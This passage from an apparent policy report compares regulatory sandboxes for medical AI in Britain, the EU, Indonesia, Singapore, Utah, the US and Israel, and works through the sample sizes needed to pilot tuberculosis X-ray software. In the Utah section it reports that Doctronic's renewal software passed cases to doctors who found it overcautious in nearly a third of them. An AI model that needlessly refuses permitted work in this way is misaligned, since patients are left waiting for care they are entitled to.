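The MHRA suggests tracking how long users spend reviewing a draft and how much they edit it. Both measures are ambiguous, since fewer edits could mean either a better draft or a careless reader. A hospital could find out which by having a second clinician compare a random sample of signed-off notes with the original record each month. Twenty notes a month would be enough to detect a large drop in checking, but not a gradual decline.

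This finding undermines a common compromise for weak regulators, which is to admit an unproven tool on condition that a clinician stays in charge. The clinician may provide real oversight in the first month but little by the twelfth. Oversight is weakest where one nurse sees 80 patients a day, which is also where a ministry most wants the tool.

### What the evaluators found

The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot through observation, documents and interviews with 25 people. Participants found the Airlock open and collaborative, and valued direct access to the regulator. They also thought the short schedule limited how deeply they could explore the problems. The schedule was short partly because government funding was annual, so the team had to fit everything into a financial year.

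Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase and also found strong satisfaction. Participants complained about administrative work and unclear terms, and technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing. The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had not yet produced enough clear guidance or policy changes to help companies outside it. Interviewees in the pilot evaluation had already said that practical public guidance should be the main output.

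This complaint matters because the public benefit of an advisory sandbox depends on the regulator turning what companies learn into rules for everybody. Four companies learned a great deal in one round and seven in the next, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page still states that the programme's reports are not formal guidance. Neither evaluation measured whether any product reached patients sooner or caused less harm as a result, and participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of either.

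The MHRA launched a third phase on 6 October 2026, with longer tests and a focus on monitoring products after sale. It now also accepts academics and others who want to propose solutions, which may help with the complaint about outputs.

### The mental health Airlock and the National Commission

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE opened a separate Airlock for mental health, within a programme that the Wellcome foundation funds. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. NICE will use the project to work out how to assess AI mental health products for the NHS, so companies can discuss evidence at the same time with the regulator and the body that advises on buying. As with any sandbox, though, makers of general chatbots do not have to apply.

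Larger changes may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory group hosted by the MHRA that reported on 10 September. Its 44 recommendations include wider use of sandboxes to develop good practice and safe ways of introducing products, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44.

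The Commission also proposed staged authorisation. A product would first go to hospitals and clinics that can show they are ready for AI, under extra controls, while the maker gathers the evidence for full authorisation. The government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

The Commission therefore kept the Airlock separate from market authorisation. Early access would be a form of authorisation with legal conditions, and the sandbox would help to work out how to provide it safely. The Commission also called for fines on manufacturers that break the rules, and for a closer look at low-risk software that makers now register without any outside check. These proposals require a regulator that can authorise, inspect and punish.

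### What a European sandbox grants and withholds

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to move it to 2 August 2027. Small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs.

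The company and the national authority agree a plan for testing the system for a limited time. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Notified bodies must take the report positively into account and use it to speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent". The report therefore has legal weight that the Airlock's case studies lack, but it is only evidence, and the notified body can still refuse the certificate. The authority may publish the report only if the company agrees, so a ministry outside the EU may have to ask the company for it.

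Authorities cannot fine a company under the AI Act for breaches during a sandbox test, as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers other laws, such as medical device law, only if the authority responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage it causes, so a patient harmed during the test has the same right to sue as any other patient. The authority can also stop a test that poses serious risks.

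The protection from fines currently matters little for medical AI, because the agreement of May 2026 also delayed the Act's main requirements for AI in regulated products until August 2028. Until then, makers of diagnostic software have few duties under the Act that they could breach.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would provide for sandboxes under the device rules, which determine whether a product can be sold. The reform would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements, including those on sandboxes, apply only indirectly. If Parliament and the Council adopt it, makers of medical AI may find a device sandbox more useful than the AI sandboxes that member states are now building.

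### When there is no approval to move on to

In the UK and the EU, an advisory sandbox is safe partly because approval is a separate legal requirement. A company that leaves the Airlock without approval cannot lawfully sell its device, so the regulator can explore doubtful products freely. Where no law requires approval, a company could discuss its symptom checker with the ministry one day and sell it to a private hospital the next.

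The Airlock also depends on things that a weak regulator lacks. To find gaps in regulation, its staff compare each product with existing laws, standards and guidance, using the five to ten most relevant documents for each problem. In a country without device law, this comparison would mainly show that the law is missing. Many countries also have no equivalent of the approved bodies, NICE and university experts who take part in the workshops, and local start-ups may not have the data and computing that the Airlock expects them to bring.

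Much of what the MHRA learned is also available free. A ministry does not need its own sandbox to learn that language models produce outputs outside their declared purpose, or that a second language model does a poor job of evaluating the first. It can address both problems in its next purchase contract by asking for sample outputs and regular checks by clinicians.

The workshop is the part most worth copying. An agency could invite the bodies that license clinics and protect data, along with some radiographers and a supplier, to work through a case in which tuberculosis software misses the disease in a nine-year-old, although it was not intended for children that young. Participants would have to say who can order the clinic to stop, who informs the family and who checks whether other clinics have used the software the same way. If nobody can answer, the law needs a provision to settle the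 question. Twelve people for two days, with ten days of preparation, would take 34 staff-days across several agencies, compared with about 205 for putting one tool through a full sandbox in the earlier example.

These lessons are useful only if somebody is drafting a law, decree or contract that can use them. Before inviting companies, a ministry should decide which document that will be and set its date. Otherwise its sandbox will draw the same main complaint as the Airlock, without the British approval system to protect patients in the meantime.

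It should also forbid participants from mentioning the sandbox in their advertising. The MHRA can say that selection is not approval and expect buyers to check for approval. But in a country that doesn't approve medical AI, a place in the ministry's sandbox may be the closest thing to an official endorsement that a hospital can find.

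## Running a sandbox that lets tools into patient care

Of the sandboxes that let products reach real patients, Indonesia's comes closest to standing in for approval. Its health ministry requires companies to advertise their place in the sandbox by displaying the ministry's logo.

### Indonesia's first 15 companies

During the Covid pandemic, Indonesian telemedicine companies held 17.9 million consultations, according to their trade association. *Introducing a Regulatory Sandbox Into the Indonesian Health System* (2023) explains that the health ministry had no specific regulations for these companies, so they registered with the communications ministry as providers of electronic systems. A sandbox for them therefore had almost no rules to relax, and instead added supervision for businesses that already had patients.

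Indonesia's health ministry created its sandbox by decree in April 2023. *Indonesian Ministry of Health's Regulatory Sandbox Policy on Digital Health Innovation*, by Alawiya, Utami and Rahmah, describes five stages. Companies register, then the ministry records them, tests those it selects, issues recommendations, and coaches the recommended companies for a year or more. The ministry asks for periodic reports and can revoke a company's status.

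Selected companies must display the Ministry of Health's logo from the trial stage, with a label meaning "supervised by the Ministry of Health", while companies that have only registered may not use it. After a recommendation, the label changes to "dibina", which English-language accounts translate as "mentored", "fostered" or even "developed" by the ministry. So patients could see the logo on a service before the ministry had any test results.

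The ministry tested telemedicine first. It chose 15 of the 61 companies that registered, and all but one, which was about to close, completed the tests. On 21 December 2023 the ministry announced that none had earned a full recommendation, according to DailySocial's *Ministry of Health Announces Results of "Regulatory Sandbox" on 14 Healthtech Platforms*. Six received a conditional recommendation and three months to make changes. The other eight had six months to improve or lose their status. Most had minor shortcomings in access for people with disabilities, such as a missing text-to-speech feature.

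All 14 could use the logo in the meantime. The six with conditional recommendations got the "dibina" label before they had made their changes. DailySocial told readers that they no longer needed to hesitate to use these services.

By May 2024 the six had full recommendations, as Kompas reported in *Six Digital Health Platforms Receive Recommendations from the Ministry of Health* (2024). They included Halodoc and Alodokter, two of the country's best-known health apps. Three days before the ministry announced the result, the health minister attended the signing of a cooperation agreement with Alodokter's parent company. There is no evidence that the agreement affected the grade, but the ministry was seeking a partnership with a company it was also grading.

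*The Digital Healthcare Transformation Journey in Indonesia*, a later presentation by a ministry official, Kurniawan, lists nine of the 15 as mentored, five as monitored and one as having stepped down. None failed outright. The ministry may have selected well, since it took only a quarter of the applicants, or the scheme may have had no practical way to fail a company that was already serving the public.

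### What the ministry measured

The 2023 tests covered functionality, security, data privacy, inclusivity and data exchange with SATUSEHAT, the national health data platform. Another test varied by type of service. For telemedicine, it examined how companies governed consultations, prescribing and medical information. Alawiya and colleagues list a "safety test" where DailySocial describes a check on data protection. The Indonesian word "keamanan" can mean either safety or security, so English readers may assume the ministry tested for harm to patients when it tested data protection.

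This approach is defensible for a video consultation, where the quality of the advice depends mainly on a licensed doctor. It works much less well when software produces the advice.

AI was the main theme among the prototypes in the next round, which opened in 2025. Individuals, groups, government agencies and private companies could apply with anything from an idea to a finished product, according to the Indonesian Ministry of Health's *The 2025 Health Sandbox Is Officially Open!* (2025). The ministry split the participants into three schemes.

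| Scheme | Participants | Assessment criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation development, for prototypes | 11 | Integration with SATUSEHAT, readiness, public acceptance |
| Expanding the use of existing products | 5 | Readiness and resilience, scalability, sustainability |
| Developing policy from innovations | 9 | Accessibility, availability, acceptance, quality |

The prototypes included a genetic test with lifestyle advice from AI, and software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical summaries. The Indonesian Ministry of Health (2026) reports that three teams judged them in July 2026. A technical unit of the ministry compared each product with needs and data from the field, a panel of technology and AI professionals assessed it, and the Pijar Foundation, which ran the mentoring, reviewed the business side. Prototypes that pass receive "Recommended" status and a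 place in the ministry's online directory.

The three criteria for prototypes do not include clinical accuracy. The technical unit's comparison may have covered it, as may "quality" in the policy scheme, but a company did not have to reach any published level of accuracy to earn the status. A note-taking tool that sometimes records the wrong drug would still score well if it sent its notes reliably to SATUSEHAT, and the mistake would then reach every other hospital that reads the patient's record. The criteria would also miss a note-taking tool that drifts into clinical advice, as Tortus sometimes appeared to do in the AI Airlock.

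### What "Recommended" status permits

The recommendation gives a company few new legal rights. As Alawiya and colleagues describe the decree, it does not require telemedicine companies to pass the sandbox before treating patients, nor did it require the 46 companies that the ministry did not select to close. The benefit is commercial, since a company can show hospitals and patients that the ministry has examined it. But the status looks much like a licence, with a test, a public mark, regular reports, renewal and possible revocation.

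Indonesia has a separate system for medical devices, under which a maker needs a distribution permit from a different part of the same health ministry. "Recommended" status does not replace that permit, and the ministry's release on the 2026 assessments does not mention device registration. A hospital manager could easily conclude that a product the ministry recommends is also approved as a device. The genetic test might well need a permit, depending on its declared purpose, while a tool that only transcribes might not.

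The ministry could remove much of this confusion by printing the device permit number, or the words "not registered as a medical device", next to each entry in its directory.

The legal basis is also weak. The 2023 decree rested on a 2009 health law, which a new health law replaced later in 2023. A 2024 government regulation then called for limited-scale testing of health technology and required the minister to set out the details in a ministerial regulation, which ranks above a decree. Alawiya and colleagues found that the minister had not issued one when they wrote. They argue that the decree conflicts with the newer rules and lost its force along with the 2009 law.

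The decree may still be in force if the new law kept older rules valid until ministers replaced them, as statutes often do. There is less doubt that the government told the ministry to write a particular kind of rule and that the ministry went on using another. This might not matter while every company is happy with its grade, but a company that lost its status could challenge the ministry's power to remove it.

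The 2024 regulation is more demanding than the criteria for prototypes. It requires limited-scale testing to cover the technology's benefits and safety, licensing, consumer protection and the health workers involved. If the minister writes these requirements into a new regulation, with a clinical test for each type of product, the sandbox would be much closer to checking evidence the way formal approval does.

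### The malaria sandbox

Researchers at Universitas Gadjah Mada had already planned an Indonesian sandbox for malaria technology, including digital diagnosis and surveillance. *Introducing a Regulatory Sandbox Into the Indonesian Health System* reports on seven online focus groups and two interviews held between April 2020 and December 2021 with regulators, companies, health workers and academics. Most participants knew little about sandboxes. They worried about data protection, the time it takes to write rules, and poor internet in areas where malaria is common.

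The work produced a handbook, a registration website, a ministry decree on reviewers and a call for companies to apply. No patient took part, so the study provides no evidence that a sandbox makes malaria tools safer or brings them to clinics sooner. It is better evidence of how long preparation takes, since the team spent about 20 months on the work before companies could apply, even with the ministry's support. A reorganisation within the ministry complicated the work.

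Many of the companies also had experience with video consultations but understood little about the malaria programme. A ministry that starts from a disease, as the World Bank advises, may find that local companies have built products for other purposes.

### Singapore's route from sandbox to licence

Singapore's health ministry ran a sandbox for telemedicine and mobile medical services from 2018 to 2021. Tromp reports in *Designing and Governing Digital Health Regulatory Sandboxes* that companies entered by invitation and that the ministry waived no rules for them. The ministry drew on what it learned for the Healthcare Services Act, whose licensing rules for telemedicine took effect in 2023.

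The participants' experience helped shape a law that also applied to competitors who had never entered the sandbox, so participants gained no permanent special status. Indonesia also started with popular services and few rules, but it used its sandbox to grade individual companies before it had settled the rules for all of them.

Tromp compares the Singapore scheme with two British ones and concludes that a narrow scope produces firmer rules. Singapore's scheme covered two services and led to a law, while the broader British schemes led to guidance. Three cases cannot establish this, and Singapore may have been more willing to legislate from the start. A narrow scope still makes sense for a small agency, since writing rules for one kind of product takes fewer specialists than writing rules for many. Indonesia has mapped 17 types of digital health product for its sandbox and had reached six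 by Kurniawan's count.

A newer Singaporean scheme does relax the rules. Public hospitals increasingly build their own AI, and the Health Sciences Authority, which regulates devices, decided in February 2026 to exempt some of it from product registration and from the need for a manufacturer's licence. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, sets out the conditions:

- The software must fall into the two lowest of Singapore's four risk classes and concern conditions that are not critical.
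- A senior hospital doctor, of consultant rank or above, oversees its design, validation and output.
- The hospital declares every year that it meets the international quality standard for device makers.
- The hospital's chief executive or the chair of its medical board signs off its use.
- The hospital notifies the regulator before using the software on patients, and tells patients that it is using it.

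The regulator will also talk to developers about full registration once a tool spreads more widely across public healthcare. Duties to report problems still apply. Some respondents to the consultation wanted the sandbox to include private hospitals and software companies. The authority excluded them for now but said it would consider widening the scope.

The scheme's main weakness is that the hospital assesses its own tool. But the hospital is also the maker and the user, so it cannot blame a supplier when something goes wrong, and the regulator knows what is running and where. Anyone can also check the exemption's boundary, because a tool gets more scrutiny once it leaves the institution that built it. A weak regulator could copy this boundary fairly easily, but copying the whole exemption would be riskier, because Singapore has a device regulator at WHO's highest maturity level that can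 inspect a hospital if its declaration looks doubtful.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah has waived a much more basic rule, that only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to temporarily suspend state rules for companies testing AI in any industry. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and the service opened in January 2026.

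A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

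The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, sets three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and patients keep their full right to sue the company.

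Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, the waiver is not an endorsement, and the company may not mention it in advertising or the media without written permission. Even so, the state announced the launch in a release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, which quoted Doctronic's co-chief executive. Many patients may have seen that headline without reading the agreement.

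A state cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal rules also technically forbid AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene, which could change under new leadership.

### What the Utah results show

Before launch, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by Doctronic's founders. The software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. But the study covered new complaints, and treating those is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug that someone has taken for six years. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that the evidence was limited and that nobody planned an independent evaluation.

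The state published results from the first five months. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it overcautious in almost a third of them.

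A second doctor then looked at the disputed renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors accepted the software's recommendation, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. One doctor would have held back about 65 of them, and two doctors together about 22. If the software had sent all 720 to the pharmacy without review, the monthly sample in the third phase would pick up between one and seven of the doubtful renewals. Most doubtful renewals would probably have done no harm, because a doctor who asks for a blood test often renews the drug afterwards. But the sample is too small to catch a rare, serious mistake before it reaches a patient.

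Agreement is also a limited measure here. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could not tell whether it had failed to ask something or the patient had forgotten a diagnosis. The list of permitted drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on kidney function. A patient who doesn't know their latest kidney result could answer honestly and still lead both the software and the doctor to renew the wrong dose. The American College of Physicians told the state's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently.

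The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that about three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious incident, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. With so few patients, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. When no harm occurs in *n* patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so 250 patients without harm would be consistent with a rate of 1.2%. A doctor also approved every renewal, so the record is for the software and the doctor together, while the third phase will rely mostly on the software.

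Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often the tool matches doctors among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. Utah did better with its second renewal waiver, for psychiatric drugs, which requires the company to exceed 98% agreement with doctors in the first stage and 99% in the next, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would have missed the first mark, and so would 97%, although the two pilots may not measure agreement in the same way.

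### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

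The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the state could cancel at any time. This defends the first phase well, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases, in which doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

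The state did respond to the criticism by setting up a joint working group with the board and beginning an independent review of the data. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board list clearer terms on liability, stronger requirements on health records and the removal of one drug. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board from the start, so the state could easily have had the board's advice before launch.

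The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Its 12-month agreement took effect at signing, more than two months before the first patient, and was due to expire in late October unless the state granted the one extension allowed. Utah kept adding companies before this first pilot had produced any evidence on unsupervised renewals. By October it had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined the programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

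### The federal TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a national scheme for digital devices for long-term problems such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. A chosen maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the maker collects and reports data on how patients do.

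TEMPO, like the FDA's antibody test policy, relies on a promise not to enforce the rules, but its limits are much tighter. It admits at most about 40 manufacturers and ties their products to a Medicare payment model that pays care providers partly according to patients' results.

Payment by results gives clinics a reason to drop an app that does not lower blood pressure. It is less likely to reveal rare harms, because an app can lower patients' average blood pressure while giving a few of them dangerous advice. Medicare planned to start the payments in July 2026, so it is too early to judge the pilot by its outcomes.

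### Israel starts with autonomous tools

Singapore's hospital scheme admits only low-risk software, and Utah chose renewals partly because they seemed routine. Israel has started with the hardest products. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Regulatory Sandbox for Breakthrough AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2026) invited highly autonomous medical AI, including systems that do more than support a doctor's decision. Companies could apply between January and April 2026, and the programme offers funding and regulatory guidance.

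In July the authority and the health ministry chose three companies, which work on pregnancy care, heart failure and home ultrasound. The companies will test their systems in hospitals, JNS reports in *Israel launches AI healthcare sandbox*.

A good argument for this order is that existing rules fit autonomous systems worst, so a regulator has the most to learn from them. But their mistakes are also more dangerous, since a system that manages heart failure without a doctor could harm a patient before anyone reviews its decision. The Innovation Authority's job is to help Israeli companies grow, so the health ministry has to be able to stop a test that the state is paying for.

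### What separates a test from an unofficial licence

An unofficial licence is a status that buyers treat as permission, even though nobody with the power to approve the product has checked that it is safe and accurate. The three best-documented schemes differ on the choices that create such a licence.

| Design choice | Indonesia | Singapore's hospital AI | Utah's prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
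| Position without the sandbox | Telemedicine companies could operate anyway | The hospital would need a licence and registration | Unlawful |
| Limit on use | Telemedicine companies kept serving the public | Low-risk tools in public hospitals | Fixed drug list, with full review for the first 1,250 patients |
| What decides success | Integration, readiness and acceptance, for prototypes | Validation under a senior doctor | Agreement with doctors |
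| Who judges | Ministry staff, technology experts and a foundation | The hospital | The company's doctors, later with an independent review |
| Public mark | Ministry logo or "Recommended" status | None, but patients are told | No advertising without permission |
| If the arrangement ends | The company carries on without the mark | Normal device rules apply | Renewals become unlawful again |

The last row matters most. Utah can end its pilot by notice, and the company then loses its protection from ordinary law. Indonesia's ministry can withdraw a logo, but a telemedicine company can keep treating patients. A regulator can take more risk in whom it admits when the law already forbids the activity, as with the AI Airlock. Before the test starts, a country without such a law has to create a way to shut the tool down. In public clinics, it can use a contract under which the software stops working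 on a fixed date unless the ministry renews the contract.

For private clinics, the ministry would need to ban a type of product outside the sandbox. Companies could then sell it lawfully only by getting into the sandbox, so the ministry would have to treat every serious applicant fairly. Under such a ban, the 46 companies that Indonesia rejected would have had to shut down. An agency that can supervise only one or two tools a year should not attempt this for a common product, because it would be granting a monopoly.

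A sandbox needs measures that a dangerous product would fail. Tuberculosis software that misses half of the people who have the disease could still send perfect data to a national platform, run smoothly in every clinic and please patients who like quick answers. It would pass all three of Indonesia's criteria for prototypes. A ministry that can't measure accuracy can still test data integration, provided that the label it awards names what it tested. For example, the label could say "Connects to the national health record", which is true and useful, rather than "Recommended", which encourages buyers to assume that the software is also accurate.

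Regulators also have to set pass marks before they see the results. The state had already announced a groundbreaking partnership by the time Doctronic's 91% arrived, and such an announcement puts officials under pressure to accept the number. A mark set in advance lets them say no without seeming to change their minds. The test period should start with the first patient, and the permission should grow only when the product passes, so that a slow start leads to a longer test instead of a rushed one.

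Finally, someone outside the body that promotes the sandbox needs a veto. Indonesia's ministry describes its sandbox as a way to speed up innovation, a commerce department hosts Utah's, and an agency that funds companies helps to run Israel's. These bodies have reasons to want participants to succeed. The people who license doctors or register devices have less to gain from a product's success, and they will have to deal with the product once the sandbox closes.

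## Testing a tool on local patients

A pass mark protects patients only if the test is large enough to distinguish a good tool from a bad one. Suppose a ministry plans to try tuberculosis X-ray software on 2,000 people aged 15 and over, and expects 1% of them, or 20 people, to have the disease. That rate is realistic for community screening. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021) reported 99 confirmed cases among 9,914 people in rural South Africa (*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*).

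The ministry first chooses the tool, then decides what question the test should answer and what result counts as a pass. Next it runs the software alongside normal care without showing staff the scores, and uses local data to set the score at which staff will refer people. Staff should act on the scores only after this step, and the test should then include a comparison group.

### Choosing the tool and fixing the question

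A good first tool to test does work that nobody is doing already, and its mistakes are easy to catch. In tuberculosis screening, a false alarm leads to a sputum test, but a patient whose disease is missed goes home untreated and may infect others.

Products that do the same job vary widely in accuracy. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial products on the same X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. Two products had an AUROC near 0.9 and three were below 0.8. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* describes another comparison of 12 products, in a mostly older population in Vietnam, in which seven did at least as well as radiologists and some of the others did poorly.

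The question should fit in one sentence that names the software version, the patients, the equipment and the test used to determine who is ill. For the pilot, it could be: "Does version 4, on X-rays from our two mobile units, flag at least 90% of people aged 15 and over whose sputum shows tuberculosis, and no more than 30% of the others?" Those figures match the WHO target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which Qin and colleagues used.

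The choice of reference test can greatly change how accurate a tool appears. In the South African survey, the software had an AUROC of 0.78 for people with tuberculosis in their sputum, but 0.96 for people whose X-rays looked like tuberculosis to a radiologist and who had no positive sputum test. A pilot that uses the radiologist's opinion as the reference would mostly measure how well the software agrees with radiologists, and in this survey the radiologist had called the X-rays of 19 of the 99 confirmed cases normal.

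Sputum tests miss people too. Of the 258 cases in Qin and colleagues' sample, 61 were positive on culture, where a laboratory grows the bacteria, but not on the rapid molecular test Xpert. Another 70 were positive on Xpert but not on culture. If a pilot can afford only one of the tests, its research question should state that limit.

### What 2,000 people can show

At 1% prevalence the pilot should include 20 people with tuberculosis, although chance alone could easily make it 12 or 29. If the software flags 18 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 90%. The textbook formula for the uncertainty is

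*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of cases and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Here it gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the top end, because the formula fails when *n* is small and *p* is close to 1. Wilson's formula copes better:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If the software finds 18 of 20 cases, the company could truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the ministry would not know whether the software misses one case in 30 or almost one in three.

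A pass mark of 18 out of 20 is therefore unreliable. Software with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass by luck about one time in five, and software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about one time in three. If the ministry set a stricter rule, that the bottom of the confidence interval must be above 80%, the software would have to find all 20 cases. With a true sensitivity of 90%, that would happen only 12% of the time.

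To find out how many cases are enough, the ministry can turn the textbook formula round. If *d* is the margin of error it will accept, then

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 139 patients with the disease (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025). Qin and colleagues give 138 as the minimum for the same target. At 1% prevalence, the ministry would have to screen about 13,900 people to find that many.

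| Cases in the test | People to screen at 1% prevalence | 95% interval if the software finds 90% | Chance that software with 80% true sensitivity scores 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 70–97% | 21% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 79–96% | 5% |
| 139 | 13,900 | 84–94% | Under 1% |

The pilot measures specificity much more precisely than sensitivity, because 1,980 of its 2,000 people don't have tuberculosis. If the software clears 90% of them, the margin of error is about 1.3 points. The ministry can then estimate fairly precisely how many people without tuberculosis the software would send for sputum tests in similar places.

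Rare harms are the hardest to measure. If a harm has a true rate of *r*, the chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the limit used earlier for Utah's prescription pilot. After 2,000 uses without serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000. At that rate, a national programme that screened a million people a year would seriously harm 1,500 of them.

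Even this figure is too optimistic for missed cases, because only patients who have tuberculosis can be used to estimate how often the software misses it. If the software found all 20 cases in the pilot, it could still be missing about 14% of cases in general.

A short sandbox can therefore measure false alarms and workload, but it provides little evidence about missed cases or rare harm. Time alone does not rule out a larger test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The project screened 14,739 people in about a year with an X-ray truck that went out roughly three times a week. But the laboratory tested sputum from only about 4,000 of them, and a full accuracy study would need a sample from everyone. A test also needs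 fewer people where the disease is more common. About 4.3% of the people screened in Tondo tested positive, and at that rate finding 139 cases would require screening about 3,200 people.

### Adding known cases

Most ministries will find it cheaper to use existing X-rays than to take new ones. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues tested a product on 1,890 stored images, 289 of them from people with tuberculosis (*Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, 2025). At 1% prevalence, finding that many cases would mean screening almost 29,000 people.

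An enriched sample like this is misleading about the workload. If software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, about one in three people it flags will have tuberculosis in a sample where 15% have the disease, as in Lusaka. In a community where 1% have it, the figure is about one in 34. A ministry should take the specificity from such a study and recalculate the number of follow-up tests at its own prevalence.

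The stored cases may also be easier to detect than those a screening programme needs to find. In the Lusaka study, 91.5% of participants had at least one symptom, compared with only 20 of the 99 confirmed cases in the South African survey. Advanced disease tends to be more visible on an X-ray, so the best stored cases come from past community surveys.

The maker must not have trained its software on the test images. In the South African comparison, the Stop TB Partnership ran the products and gave the companies access to only four image files, which were for checking compatibility and were left out of the study.

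The ministry can then measure sensitivity on stored X-rays that include at least 139 cases, and use the pilot of 2,000 people to measure specificity and find out what goes wrong in the clinics.

### Running the software unseen

In the first part of the pilot, staff X-ray people and decide what to do as they normally would. The software scores every image, but nobody in the clinic sees the scores, because a clinician who saw a high score would look harder at the X-ray and ask more questions. The ministry could then no longer tell what the clinic would have found without the software. Staff do see the sputum results, so anyone who tests positive gets treatment.

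Everyone in a study of tuberculosis screening software should give sputum, whatever score the software gives them. If only the people it flags give a sample, the study cannot find the cases it missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda and, for most of the study, asked for sputum only from those who scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to assume how common tuberculosis was among the rest. If 0.1% of the low scorers had it, sensitivity at the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5 was 79.1%. If 0.3% did, it was 65.6%.

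In the pilot, about 1,660 people would score below 0.1 if the scores were spread as in Uganda, and between two and five of the 20 cases could be among them. Testing a random 300 of the low scorers would be too few to show how many, since the laboratory would find no cases about three times in four at the lower figure and about two times in five at the higher one. A ministry that cannot afford 2,000 sputum tests should publish sensitivity as a range calculated under several assumptions, as Sung and colleagues did.

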